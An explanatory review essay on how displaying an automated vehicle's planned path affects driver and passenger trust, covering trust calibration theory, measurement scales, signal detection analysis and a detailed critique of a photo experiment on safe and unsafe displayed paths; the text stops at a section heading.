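# Does showing an automated vehicle's planned manoeuvre raise or lower trust, and why can transparency fail to calibrate it?

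## Planned-manoeuvre displays, trust and calibration

A planned-manoeuvre display uses pictures, sound or text to show the user of an automated vehicle what the vehicle is about to do. The typical example is a coloured path that seems to lie on the road ahead and bends left shortly before the car does. Designers hope that people who can see the plan will trust the vehicle when it deserves trust and step in when it doesn't.

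Displaying an automated vehicle's planned manoeuvre could raise or lower trust, depending on the plan shown. A passenger who sees the path curve around a parked van before the steering wheel moves has some reason to think the vehicle has detected the van, and so has one less thing to worry about. But the display also reveals bad plans. If the path runs into the van or flickers between two lanes, the passenger learns of a problem that would otherwise have stayed hidden until the car moved, and trust should drop. A display that worked as hoped would therefore raise trust at some moments and lower it at others. Average trust over many rides could rise or fall, and a higher average is weak evidence that the display worked as intended.

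### From detection to a planned path

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) divide an automated vehicle's work into stages. Cameras, radar, laser scanners, maps and satellite positioning supply the raw data. In situation detection, software picks out the objects in the scene. In situation prediction, it estimates what those objects will do next, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will cross. In manoeuvre planning, it combines positions and predictions to choose the vehicle's trajectory.

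A display can show any of these stages, and Colley and colleagues designed one for each. For detection, they coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow. This perception display shows what the vehicle has detected, so a pedestrian without colour is one that the software missed. For prediction, they put a circle above each pedestrian, dark blue for someone about to cross, light blue for someone staying on the pavement and yellow where the intention was unclear. Arrows in front of other cars showed where those cars would probably go, and were bluer when the prediction was more certain. For planning, they drew the same kind of arrows in front of the user's own vehicle. They added all the arrows by hand in video-editing software, so viewers judged a picture of a plan rather than the output of a working planner.

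A person cannot reliably infer from a planned path alone what the software has detected or whether the car will slow down. If the path runs straight on towards a pedestrian at a crossing, the software may have missed her, or it may have detected her and predicted that she will wait. The car may also be about to brake, since a path does not necessarily show speed. A perception display that draws a correct box around the pedestrian shows that the software has detected her, but not whether the car will yield.

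A car can show its planned manoeuvre in several ways. A head-up display projects an image on or near the windscreen, so the user need not look down, but it can clutter the view. When Colley and colleagues wrote, head-up displays in production cars were still small (they give 217 by 88 millimetres for the virtual screen of a Volkswagen model), and they simulated the windscreen-wide version that their design needed. A dashboard picture leaves the windscreen clear but requires a glance away from the road. Colley and colleagues also review earlier research that used light strips, a miniature model of the surroundings and a simulated chauffeur. The car can also play a chime before a lane change or make a spoken announcement, which can state the action ("moving to the left lane"), the reason ("slow lorry ahead") or both.

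UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets approval rules for systems that assist a driver with steering and speed, already requires these systems to show the driver visually any manoeuvre they propose for confirmation. The original text also called for at least three seconds' notice, where possible, of manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), a later supplement removed the references to these self-started manoeuvres because nobody had yet proposed approving them. The rule doesn't require the display to show a path on the road, so a simple dashboard symbol would presumably satisfy it.

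### What Levels 2, 3 and 4 ask of the person in the car

The engineering association SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles the design assigns to the human and the automation, regardless of what the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while a low-level system is on is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

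At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the human supervises constantly and corrects it without being prompted. Level 2 cars can look far more independent than this description suggests. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia, November 2026) describes a Mercedes system that drives through a city from starting point to destination, but the driver must still pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel.

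At Level 3, conditional automation, the human may stop watching the road. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that the human must still resume driving within a reasonable time when the vehicle issues a take-over request, for instance before a work zone or a motorway exit. At Level 4, high automation, the car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions, and the person inside is a passenger with no duty to take over. Robotaxis are the usual example. In *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), The Straits Times reported the first worldwide requirements for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027.

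These duties change what a person with well-matched trust should do. If a car handles nearly every junction well, a Level 2 driver who knows this should still watch every junction and brake when the displayed path is wrong, while a Level 4 passenger with the same opinion of the car can reasonably read a book. A planned-manoeuvre display can increase the passenger's comfort and acceptance, but it can hardly improve safety through better interventions, because nobody expects the passenger to intervene. Walker and colleagues accordingly see excessive trust as the more serious danger at low levels of automation, and too little trust as the main, though milder, problem at high levels.

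The problem is worst with good Level 2 systems. UNECE warns in its introduction to Regulation 171 that drivers supervise a system less as it gets better, and can even mistake it for full automation. According to 2026 meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative worried that draft amendments on hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system would bring these systems too close to automated driving.

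Supervision matters most in a silent failure, when the automation fails without a warning or take-over request. Such failures are possible under Regulation 171, which requires manufacturers to document any system limit that the system itself cannot detect and to justify why this is safe. A driver can catch a silent failure only through situation awareness, which means noticing what is around the vehicle, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Displaying the planned path could help with this last step, provided that the driver checks it against the road.

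### Trust, calibration and reliance

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour, such as whether the person leaves the automation in control or takes over.

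People's trust in automation may not match how they use it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what they do. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on. A driver who distrusts a lane change may also fail to stop it because the car finishes before the driver reacts.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In a car, according to *The more you know* (2019), drivers who undertrust the automation lose its benefits, while those who overtrust it endanger themselves and everyone nearby.

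Lee and See also define resolution as how precisely trust varies with capability. Resolution is poor when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Trust sensitivity applies the same idea to two cases, measuring the difference between trust when the vehicle behaves safely and trust when it does not. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee calibration, since trust can fall when the vehicle behaves unsafely and still be much too high.

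One group of users can overtrust a car in some situations and undertrust it in others. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, asked three engineers to rate how reliably their planned vehicle would handle nine urban situations. Sixty-two users then approached the same situations in a simulator, which paused before each one played out so that they could rate how sure they were that the vehicle would cope. Users' trust was lower than the engineers' ratings in three situations, including a pedestrian crossing, and higher in two. In the other four, the difference was not statistically significant.

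The benchmark is weak because it is the opinion of three people about a car still under development. Users' general trust also rose over the session, from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale, although they never saw the car deal with any of the nine situations, so trust can evidently rise without much relevant evidence.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes persistent confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance. One early study it cites defined calibration in terms of reliance. The review also describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system (a program that gives specialist advice) helped users judge its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. Vehicle displays could likewise make users' attitudes better informed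 without changing their behaviour much.

### How researchers measure trust

Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire is a common measure of trust. Its 19 items, listed in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), include "I trust the system", "The system works reliably" and "The developers take my well-being seriously". People answer on a five-point scale. The items cover competence, predictability, the developers' intentions, familiarity with similar systems and a person's general readiness to trust automation.

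This breadth creates a problem for studies of displays. One item concerns whether it is difficult to identify what the system will do next, and another whether the user could understand why things happened. A planned-manoeuvre display is almost certain to improve answers to the first, because it shows what the system will do next. If a study adds all the items together, its trust score could rise even though no participant thinks the car drives any better, so it matters whether researchers report the competence items separately. The database's reviewers also judge that the final items do not capture Körber's own definition of trust, which centres on a willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does.

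The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving measures trust in a particular moment. Holthausen (2020) built and tested it in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*. Participants in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) rated its six items on a seven-point scale right after each video. The items include "I trusted the automation in this situation", "The situation was risky" and "The AV [automated vehicle] made a safe judgment in this situation". Another item is about whether the car performed well enough for the person to do something else meanwhile, which suits Level 2 driving poorly because the driver is not allowed to do other tasks.

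Scores on the situational scale vary with how the car behaves. Holthausen found different scores after a video of a near-failure than after videos without one, and in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) all six items varied with the system's accuracy. The scale also measures something other than a person's general opinion of automation. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a validation study of several questionnaires, chose it for that reason, expecting situational and general trust to correlate without being identical.

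Single ratings are quicker still. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) asked "How comfortable would you feel relying on this AV in this specific situation?", on a scale from 0 to 10, and separately whether the person would prefer to rely on the vehicle or take control. A researcher can repeat such a question many times in one session, which is necessary for comparing safe and unsafe moments. However, researchers cannot check the internal consistency of a single-question measure, and Walker and colleagues advise in their 2023 review using one only when there is no alternative.

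All of these record what people report. Behavioural measures record how often people look at the road, whether and when they brake or steer, and whether they take up another task. These bear more directly on safety, but they don't measure trust alone. Frequent glances at the road, for example, may mean distrust or boredom. Displaying the planned path on the windscreen makes glances even harder to interpret, because a driver looking at the graphics and a driver checking the traffic are looking in nearly the same direction.

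### Trust level, trust sensitivity and decision accuracy

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a commuter's Level 2 car must pass a parked delivery van every morning. On eight mornings out of ten the car plans a safe path around the van, and on the other two it plans to pull out in front of a cyclist. Each morning the commuter rates her trust in the car from 0 to 10 before it moves out, and either intervenes or lets it proceed. She does this for ten mornings without a planned-manoeuvre display and ten with one.

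| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when the plan is safe | 6 | 9 |
| Trust when the plan is unsafe | 5 | 6 |
| Trust level (average over ten mornings) | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Trust sensitivity (safe minus unsafe) | 1 | 3 |
| Unsafe plans that she stops | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Safe plans that she interrupts | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Decision accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The display raises her trust level and triples her trust sensitivity, so she now distinguishes much better between good and bad plans in her ratings. Yet her decision accuracy, the share of mornings on which she correctly intervenes or leaves the car alone, does not change. A rating of 6 is still high enough for her to let the car continue, and the cyclist is worse off than before.

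Decision accuracy can be misleading too. A driver who never intervened on any of the ten mornings would also score 80%, because most of the plans were safe. Any study that reports a single percentage should therefore also say how many unsafe plans people stopped and how many safe ones they interrupted.

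## Theory: how seeing the plan could change trust

Displaying a planned manoeuvre could raise or lower trust, and there are good theoretical reasons to expect either. Many of these reasons come from older research on factory controls, cockpits and military robots, so applying them to a path drawn on the road takes some guesswork.

### Reasons to expect more trust

The simplest argument is that showing the plan makes the car easier to predict. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Muir presented a model for calibrating trust in decision aids in 1987. Muir later worked with Moray on a theory with three components: predictability (how well the user can foresee what the machine will do), dependability (how consistently it behaves) and faith (a general judgement that the user can rely on it). A driver normally learns to predict a car by watching it over many trips. A display of the planned path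 shows the next move immediately, so trust should grow sooner.

Muir and Moray expected trust to start from predictability and end with faith, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that their results suggested the opposite order. If new users start from faith, their early trust rests mostly on what they already believe about the car and its maker. Showing the planned manoeuvre may then affect trust less on the first few rides than the original theory implies.

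Predictability also seems to affect how much a fault reduces trust. Lee and See describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. If a car always brakes later than its driver would like, a display that marks the braking point in advance can help the driver learn that this is normal for the car. The driver may then stop minding it.

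A second argument is that the display shows passengers some of the car's inner workings. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A passenger without a display sees mostly performance. The planned path is an intermediate result of the car's computations, and Lee and See recommend showing such results in a form that users can understand. They also report that trust based on several of these kinds of information tends to be sturdier than trust based on only one. However, the path alone reveals very little about process, because it shows which route the planner selected but not why.

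Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, distinguish two kinds of surprise. The car may fail to do something the driver expects, such as moving off when the car in front does, or it may do something unexpected, such as accelerating towards a bend on a motorway exit because there is no longer a car ahead. They want designers to prevent unexpected actions above all, since these can put the driver in immediate danger. A display could warn of either kind of surprise if the warning appears early enough for the driver to use.

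A display might also help people who distrust the car too much to try it. Lee and See point out that users usually can't observe automation that carries out actions unless they rely on it, so someone who distrusts it never sees the evidence that might change their mind. While the human is still driving, a car could avoid this problem by displaying the path it would take.

Whether the extra trust would last is a separate question. Hoff and Bashir's model, which Walker and colleagues discuss in their 2023 review, divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust applies to a particular moment, and learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system and experienced with it. A display can hardly change dispositional trust, but it would affect situational trust, for instance when the path for an overtaking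 manoeuvre looks sensible, and many such moments would add up to learned trust. Walker and colleagues argue that the model doesn't separate situational from learned trust clearly enough, but the distinction is useful here because a good display should make situational trust vary a lot while learned trust settles near the car's true ability.

Learned trust can stabilise quickly, from little evidence. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially. Drivers also tend to forget limitations they have read about but never met on the road. Seeing a long run of sensible paths on the display could plausibly have the same effect.

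### Reasons to expect less trust

A display exposes the planner's errors, including those that never affect the ride. In Muir and Moray's experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), people supervised a simulated industrial process. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced their trust, even when it had no effect on the whole system's performance. A planned path could show many such signs, because planning software revises the path continually and may briefly choose a poor one, then replace it before the car follows it. A passenger with a display would see the path twitch towards the kerb and back, even though the car's motion was unaffected.

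Lee and See conclude that people's trust in an automated system tends to depend most on its worst behaviour, so displaying one alarming path might also affect trust more than displaying an hour of sensible ones.

Seeing the plan would make some passengers worry about things that had never occurred to them. Someone reading in the back of a robotaxi probably isn't wondering how much room the car will leave a cyclist, but they may well start if a screen shows the path passing very close to one. According to Lee and See, people who first expect automation to be perfect can stop using it once they find it is imperfect, so the effect may be strongest among those who trusted the car most.

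Such a fall in trust might be exactly what the designer should want. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, propose a model for people who supervise robots and other software agents, mainly in the military. It sorts the information that an interface can provide into three levels, which have nothing to do with the SAE levels of driving automation:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
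- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints that the agent took into account.
- Level 3 is the predicted outcome, with its likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

A plain path shown on the road is mostly level 1 information. Adding the words "slow lorry ahead" gives some of the reasoning (level 2), and fading the path where the software's confidence is low would add part of level 3. An interface doesn't need all three levels, because someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

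Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to increase with transparency. Revealing more about an unreliable agent should make a person who understands the information trust it less. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which presents a later version of the model, cites evidence that displaying uncertainty can instead raise trust in less reliable automation. The proposed explanation is that people come to trust the system's ability to recognise its own limits. In a car, a displayed path that fades at a confusing junction could therefore lower trust at that junction but raise trust in the car overall. A questionnaire at the end of the ride might record only the increase.

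Showing the plan could also lower trust by cluttering the display. Chen and colleagues expect workload to grow with the amount of information, because the user has to read and process it. Lee and See warn that features added to win trust, such as photographs on websites, can reduce it if they make an interface harder to use or seem manipulative. A driver who has to peer past arrows and coloured boxes to see a junction may trust the car less.

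### Why neither effect is calibration

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". In an invented example to illustrate the difference, drivers rate their trust from 0 to 100, both after the car has driven safely and after it has failed.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after safe driving | 60 | 75 |
| Trust after failures | 50 | 65 |
| Trust sensitivity | 10 | 10 |

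The display raises these drivers' trust level by 15 points, whatever the mix of safe drives and failures. But their trust sensitivity stays at 10, which means they are no better at telling the car's good driving from its bad driving.

Suppose the drivers take over whenever their trust is below 55. Without the display, they take over after failures and leave the car alone after safe driving, which is right in both cases. With the display, both ratings are above 55, so they never take over. A display that instead lowered both ratings by 15 points, to 45 and 35, would make them take over every time. The extra trust would do no harm only if the drivers also raised their threshold to between 65 and 75.

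Part of the increase could still be an improvement. If the car deserves a rating of 75 when it drives safely, the drivers without a display trusted it too little and the display corrected this. But the increase from 50 to 65 is in the wrong direction, since a failure is no reason to trust the car more.

The right threshold also depends on the driver. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define overtrust as believing that a system would do a task better than you would, when it would in fact do worse. The same trust in a lane change could therefore be reasonable for a nervous beginner and excessive for an experienced driver with a clear view. A display that changed drivers' confidence in themselves would also change how much they rely on the car, even if their opinion of it stayed the same.

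### How calibration could fail

A display could change trust in at least six ways without calibrating it, and each implies something an experiment can check.

The display may reassure people whatever it shows. Lee and See review studies in which trust depended on features with no obvious connection to a system's abilities. Cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust an interface more, and a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. A glowing path on the road may likewise raise trust just by making the technology seem sophisticated. If so, trust should rise about as much when the path runs into a parked van as when it goes around the van. Even a decorative animation unrelated to the drive should produce some of the increase.

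Users may judge the graphics instead of the driving. Researchers could test this by varying only the drawing while keeping the driving identical. If it is true, users should trust a smooth, realistic path more than a crude or jerky one. Earlier findings make this result quite likely. In research that Lee and See describe, people relied more on a system that pointed out targets when its images were more realistic, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In another experiment, brightness indicated how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. Designers could similarly vary the path's sharpness with the planner's confidence, which might help if that confidence was accurate.

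Many bad plans look bad only to someone who has seen the hazard. A path straight across a junction is fine unless a motorcycle is coming, and a driver who hasn't noticed the motorcycle has no reason to object. Carsten and Martens make a related point about the Tesla display of the time, which showed surrounding vehicles and lane markings. They say drivers find it hard to work out what the car has *not* detected. Showing the plan should therefore help when the path is absurd in itself, such as one that leads off the road, but much less when the hazard is hidden or the driver hasn't looked at it. Eye tracking could distinguish these cases. Even drivers who notice the hazard may accept the plan. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, in which people defer to a system's output even when they have evidence against it.

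The display may not show what the car will actually do. It could be based on a simplified or slightly outdated copy of the plan, or the car could fail to follow its plan. Carsten and Martens report that cars often displayed lane markings as detected but still drove out of the lane. If drivers rely on the display, they should react later than drivers without one when the car departs from the displayed path. Their trust should also fall further afterwards, because the display led them to expect a specific path and the car didn't follow it.

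Even an accurate display can take attention from the road. Carsten and Martens thought the Tesla display better suited to building trust than to keeping drivers ready to intervene, partly because it occupied their eyes and minds for longer. A head-up display only partly solves this, because people can face the road and still attend only to the graphics. People with a display should therefore miss more of the hazards it leaves out, especially in busy traffic, where there is more to watch and less time to read the display.

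Trust may change while the threshold for intervening does not. People would then rate unsafe plans lower but stop no more of them, because the lower ratings would still be above that threshold. Carsten and Martens describe such a gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour in a driving simulator. Many people intervened in situations they had said the car could handle, and some did nothing in situations they had said it could not.

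Okamura and Yamada found something similar when they displayed reliability instead of a plan. In their online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, and chose at each checkpoint between automatic inspection and checking the image themselves. In bad weather, the accuracy of the automatic inspection fell from 90% to 50%, while the researchers had designed the images so that people could get more than 75% right. An on-screen indicator always showed the current reliability, but people who had only this indicator did not change their behaviour when they were relying on the drone too much. Short warning cues, which appeared only when the software detected this overreliance, did change people's choices. The researchers inferred overtrust from those choices, so the result can't show whether participants trusted the drone less but kept relying on it. It does suggest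 that a constant display may need a prompt to go with it.

### Hits, false alarms and rare failures

Signal detection theory provides a way to measure how well people tell unsafe plans from safe ones separately from how willing they are to intervene. Treat an unsafe plan as the signal and an intervention as the response. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe plans that a driver stops, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe plans that she interrupts. (Chen and colleagues also use the theory, but for them a hit is when someone accepts a correct suggestion from the automation.)

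The theory assumes that every plan gives the driver some impression of danger, and that she intervenes when the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Unsafe plans give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, so she makes mistakes in both directions. If the impressions from safe and unsafe plans follow two bell-shaped normal curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

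Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves, and a driver who can't tell the plans apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A driver with a positive c is reluctant to intervene, and one with a negative c intervenes readily.

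Trust sensitivity and d′ are related but not interchangeable. Researchers calculate d′ from decisions, and it accounts for variability. A 10-point gap between trust in safe and unsafe plans is informative if ratings otherwise hardly vary, but it is of little use for deciding when to step in if ratings swing by 40 points from one ride to the next for no good reason.

Suppose a driver stops 80% of unsafe plans and leaves 94% of safe plans alone, so her false-alarm rate is 6%. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.06) is −1.555, her d′ is about 2.40, which means she tells safe and unsafe plans apart well. Her c is about 0.36, which means she is slightly reluctant to intervene. In an experiment where half of the plans were unsafe, her decision accuracy would be 87%, the average of 80% and 94%.

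On a real road, unsafe plans should be much rarer. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and she sees 100,000 plans. She stops 80 of the 100 unsafe plans, but she also interrupts 6% of the 99,900 safe ones, which is 5,994. Only 80 of her 6,074 interventions, about 1.3%, are needed. For half of her interventions to be needed at the same hit rate, she could interrupt only about 8 in every 10,000 safe plans, which would require a d′ of about 4.

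A rate of 1.3% can be consistent with good driving, because braking for nothing usually does little harm, while missing an unsafe plan can kill someone. If a missed unsafe plan is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless intervention, the greater harm roughly offsets the rarity of unsafe plans, and the best criterion is about 0. This driver should then intervene about 11,600 times in 100,000 plans, nearly twice as often as she does. But people might not keep using a car that they interrupted thousands of times for nothing.

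If a display only reassures her, her d′ stays at about 2.4 but her criterion rises to about 0.86, so she stops 63% of unsafe plans and interrupts 2% of safe ones. In the experiment with equal numbers of safe and unsafe plans, her decision accuracy falls from 87% to 80.5%. On the road it rises from 94% to 98% because she interrupts many fewer safe plans, but she lets 37 of the 100 unsafe plans go ahead instead of 20.

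## A photo experiment with safe and unsafe displayed paths

In *Is my AV crashing?*, Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy (2023) tested whether a displayed path reassures people even when the path is unsafe. They drew a safe path on one copy of a traffic photo and an unsafe path on another, then asked 394 drivers in Australia, online, how far they trusted the car in each. Drivers trusted the car far less when the path was unsafe, and 87% of their decisions about whether a human needed to intervene were correct.

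These numbers offer some hope that displays will help drivers catch silent failures. Swain and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the display calibrates trust, but their experiment can't show that, mostly because every photo had a path on it.

### How participants learned to read the path

The display, which Swain and colleagues call the shared intended pathway, is a coloured band on the road ahead, drawn as a head-up display might project it. The band shows the car's planned direction, and its colour shows whether the car is set to accelerate (green), cruise (yellow) or brake (red). A driver can therefore see whether the car is set to slow down for someone in its way.

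The colour code may have confused some people. The explanation of green ("maintain speed or go faster") overlapped with that of yellow (neither accelerating nor braking). Drivers also associate red with danger, but a red path towards a busy crossing is reassuring because it means the car is about to brake, whereas a green one could mean that it is about to drive into somebody. Swain and colleagues didn't compare colour schemes, so we can't tell from their results whether this mattered.

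Some photos also had a perception display, which drew blue boxes around the road users, signs and traffic lights the car had detected. Each scene had four versions, with a safe or unsafe path and with or without boxes. Every participant saw six photos, each in a randomly chosen version.

During training, participants read that a semi-automated car needs a human who pays attention and is ready to take over when the car asks. They then had to pick the correct description of such a car from four options, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who failed this check. Four pictures explained the colours and the boxes. The instructions then told participants to answer "yes" to the intervention question if the path forecast an unsafe manoeuvre and "no" if it forecast a safe one, with an example of each. Finally, participants had to answer correctly on two practice photos before they could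 move on.

In the experiment, a cross appeared for one second, followed by the photo and the question "Is human intervention required in the scenario above?" The photo stayed up until the participant chose yes or no. Participants then rated three statements about trust from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "I trust the vehicle to avoid an unsafe manoeuvre ahead". The other two were about whether the car understood the scene and whether the participant could count on it to cope safely. Six further items covered how understandable and useful the display was.

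The 394 participants were mostly young, with an average age of 28, although the oldest was 85. Some were first-year psychology students who took part for course credit, and 180 held provisional licences, which Queensland gives to new drivers. Most participants (355) lived in Queensland, although Swain and colleagues count recruitment from all over Australia as a strength of the study.

### What participants decided and how they rated the car

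| | Safe path | Unsafe path |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.46 | 2.24 |
| Time to decide | 5.96 s | 4.75 s |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 4.75 | 4.53 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 4.82 | 4.76 |

Trust sensitivity was 3.22 points, more than half the scale's range. The same scenes appeared with both safe and unsafe paths, and participants were randomly assigned to see one or the other, so the path must have caused the difference. This is the study's best-supported result. People who know what the path means and are looking at it adjust their trust to whether the path is safe, rather than being reassured simply because one is displayed.

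The average of 2.24 for unsafe paths may describe few of the participants, though, and could easily hide a minority with dangerously high trust. If one in five missed the danger and rated the car as highly as if the path had been safe, the other four would have averaged about 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale.

Of 3,151 decisions, 2,740 (87%) were correct. Guessing would have produced about 50%, assuming that random assignment made roughly half of the plans unsafe. Swain and colleagues report that participants made more errors when the path was unsafe, but they don't give the two error rates, which matter more than the overall accuracy.

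If half the plans were unsafe, the 13% error rate is the average of the share of unsafe plans people let through and the share of safe plans they wanted to interrupt. Because the first share was larger, it must lie between 13% and 26%. The invented driver in the signal detection example, who stops 80% of unsafe plans and leaves 94% of safe ones alone, would fit these results, and so would a driver who never interrupts a safe plan but lets a quarter of the unsafe ones go ahead.

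Participants were also about 1.2 seconds faster when the path was unsafe. Swain and colleagues suggest that seeing an imminent crash hurried people into mistakes. Ordinary visual search could explain the pattern equally well. People can answer as soon as they spot a collision, but if they see nothing wrong, they have to check the rest of the photo before deciding that the plan is safe. Those who stop checking too early will miss some dangers, which adds errors on unsafe plans even without panic. The researchers could have distinguished the two explanations by checking whether the mistakes on unsafe plans were unusually fast or slow.

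The average ratings for ease of use were only a little above the scale's midpoint of 4, even though participants had just had the display explained to them with pictures and practice. One of the three items asked whether it was easy to understand what the car could see. A path alone doesn't show this, which may have lowered the average. But the boxes, which do show it, raised the average only from 4.61 to 4.66, a difference that was not statistically significant.

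### Why the boxes made no difference

The boxes had no significant effect on anything Swain and colleagues measured. Average trust was 3.87 with boxes and 3.84 without, and neither the accuracy nor the speed of decisions differed reliably. Trust was higher for safe paths than for unsafe ones, which was the only one of the researchers' six predictions that held.

The boxes were the same in the safe and unsafe versions of each scene, so participants could ignore them and look only at the path without losing any information about the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that perception displays are useless.

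If the software fails to detect a cyclist on a real road, the missing box around the cyclist could be the best clue available, and a driver may notice it before the displayed path looks alarming. Swain and colleagues recognise this and propose an experiment in which the display leaves out the boxes around a few important road users. They also point to a simulator study by Phan and colleagues, in which similar graphics made drivers more aware of pedestrians, and suggest that boxes may help more when the scene is moving.

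### More decisions than the design allows

The reported total of 3,151 decisions is hard to explain. With six photos each, 394 people could make only 2,364 decisions. Even all 495 people who completed the experiment, including those the researchers excluded, would have made only 2,970.

The two practice photos could explain the reported total, because 394 people judging eight photos each would make 3,152 decisions, one more than reported. If the total does include practice answers, and the software stored them only once they were right, then all 411 errors came from the other 2,363 or so decisions. The true accuracy would then be about 83%, not 87%, and people would have let through between 17% and 35% of the unsafe plans.

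This is only a guess, and the trust analysis counts against it. That analysis has about 2,934 degrees of freedom, a number that roughly reflects how many separate ratings went into the test. This suggests there were also more than 2,364 trust ratings, yet Swain and colleagues don't mention asking about trust during practice. Perhaps everyone saw eight photos in the main experiment. Accuracy was well above chance whichever explanation is right, but the 87% figure is less certain than it looks.

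### Whether the display calibrated trust

To show that a display calibrates trust, researchers have to show that trust matches the car's abilities better with the display than without it. Swain and colleagues compared photos showing safe paths with photos showing unsafe ones but included no photos without a path, so there is no baseline for either the 87% or the trust gap.

They acknowledge this and say they can't tell whether participants would have noticed the failures without the display. They also explain that the path had to be present because it was the only thing that made a plan safe or unsafe. Without it, the two versions of a scene would be the same photo, so nobody could do better than 50% on average and the trust gap would be zero.

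That 50% isn't a fair measure of how a driver would perform without a display, because a real driver feels whether the car is slowing for the crossing and sees it drift towards the kerb. These cues might produce just as large a difference in trust, only later. The benefit of the path would then be the extra time to react, which still photos can't measure. A fair comparison needs at least moving pictures. *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), a later video experiment apparently with the same 394 people, included a condition without a display. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) have since studied other interfaces for silent failures in *From Awareness to Intent*.

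The photo experiment also can't show whether the display raises or lowers the level of trust. Average trust was about 3.85 with safe and unsafe paths weighted equally, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. But this average depends mostly on the share of unsafe paths. If only one path in 100 had been unsafe, the same ratings would have averaged about 5.43.

Swain and colleagues sensibly put the question about understanding what the car would do next in their ease-of-use scale, so a more predictable car doesn't automatically get a higher trust score, as it might on Körber's questionnaire. Another problem remains, which is that their trust items come close to repeating the intervention question on a seven-point scale. Someone who has just said that a human must intervene, because the path leads into a pedestrian, can hardly agree that the car will "avoid an unsafe manoeuvre ahead". The large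 trust gap therefore adds little to the intervention decisions, which already showed that most people could tell a safe path from an unsafe one.

The researchers could have gathered better evidence by asking questions that the path doesn't answer, such as how much participants trusted the car in general after seeing it plan a crash, or how closely they would watch it at the next junction. Even then, six unrelated photos couldn't show how trust develops. In the driving-simulator study *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that trust fell immediately after an automation failure and then recovered fully. A driver's trust may fall and recover in a similar way after one bad path and a week of good ones, but a single rating taken after the bad path would record only the drop.

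In their abstract, Swain and colleagues also describe the display as calibrating perceived ease of use and usefulness. This uses "calibrating" very loosely, because they had predicted that these ratings would be about the same for safe and unsafe plans, and usefulness differed by less than a tenth of a point, which they call negligible. If anything, a display that reveals an impending crash should seem more useful than one that confirms that the plan is safe.

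### Finding unsafe plans when they are common

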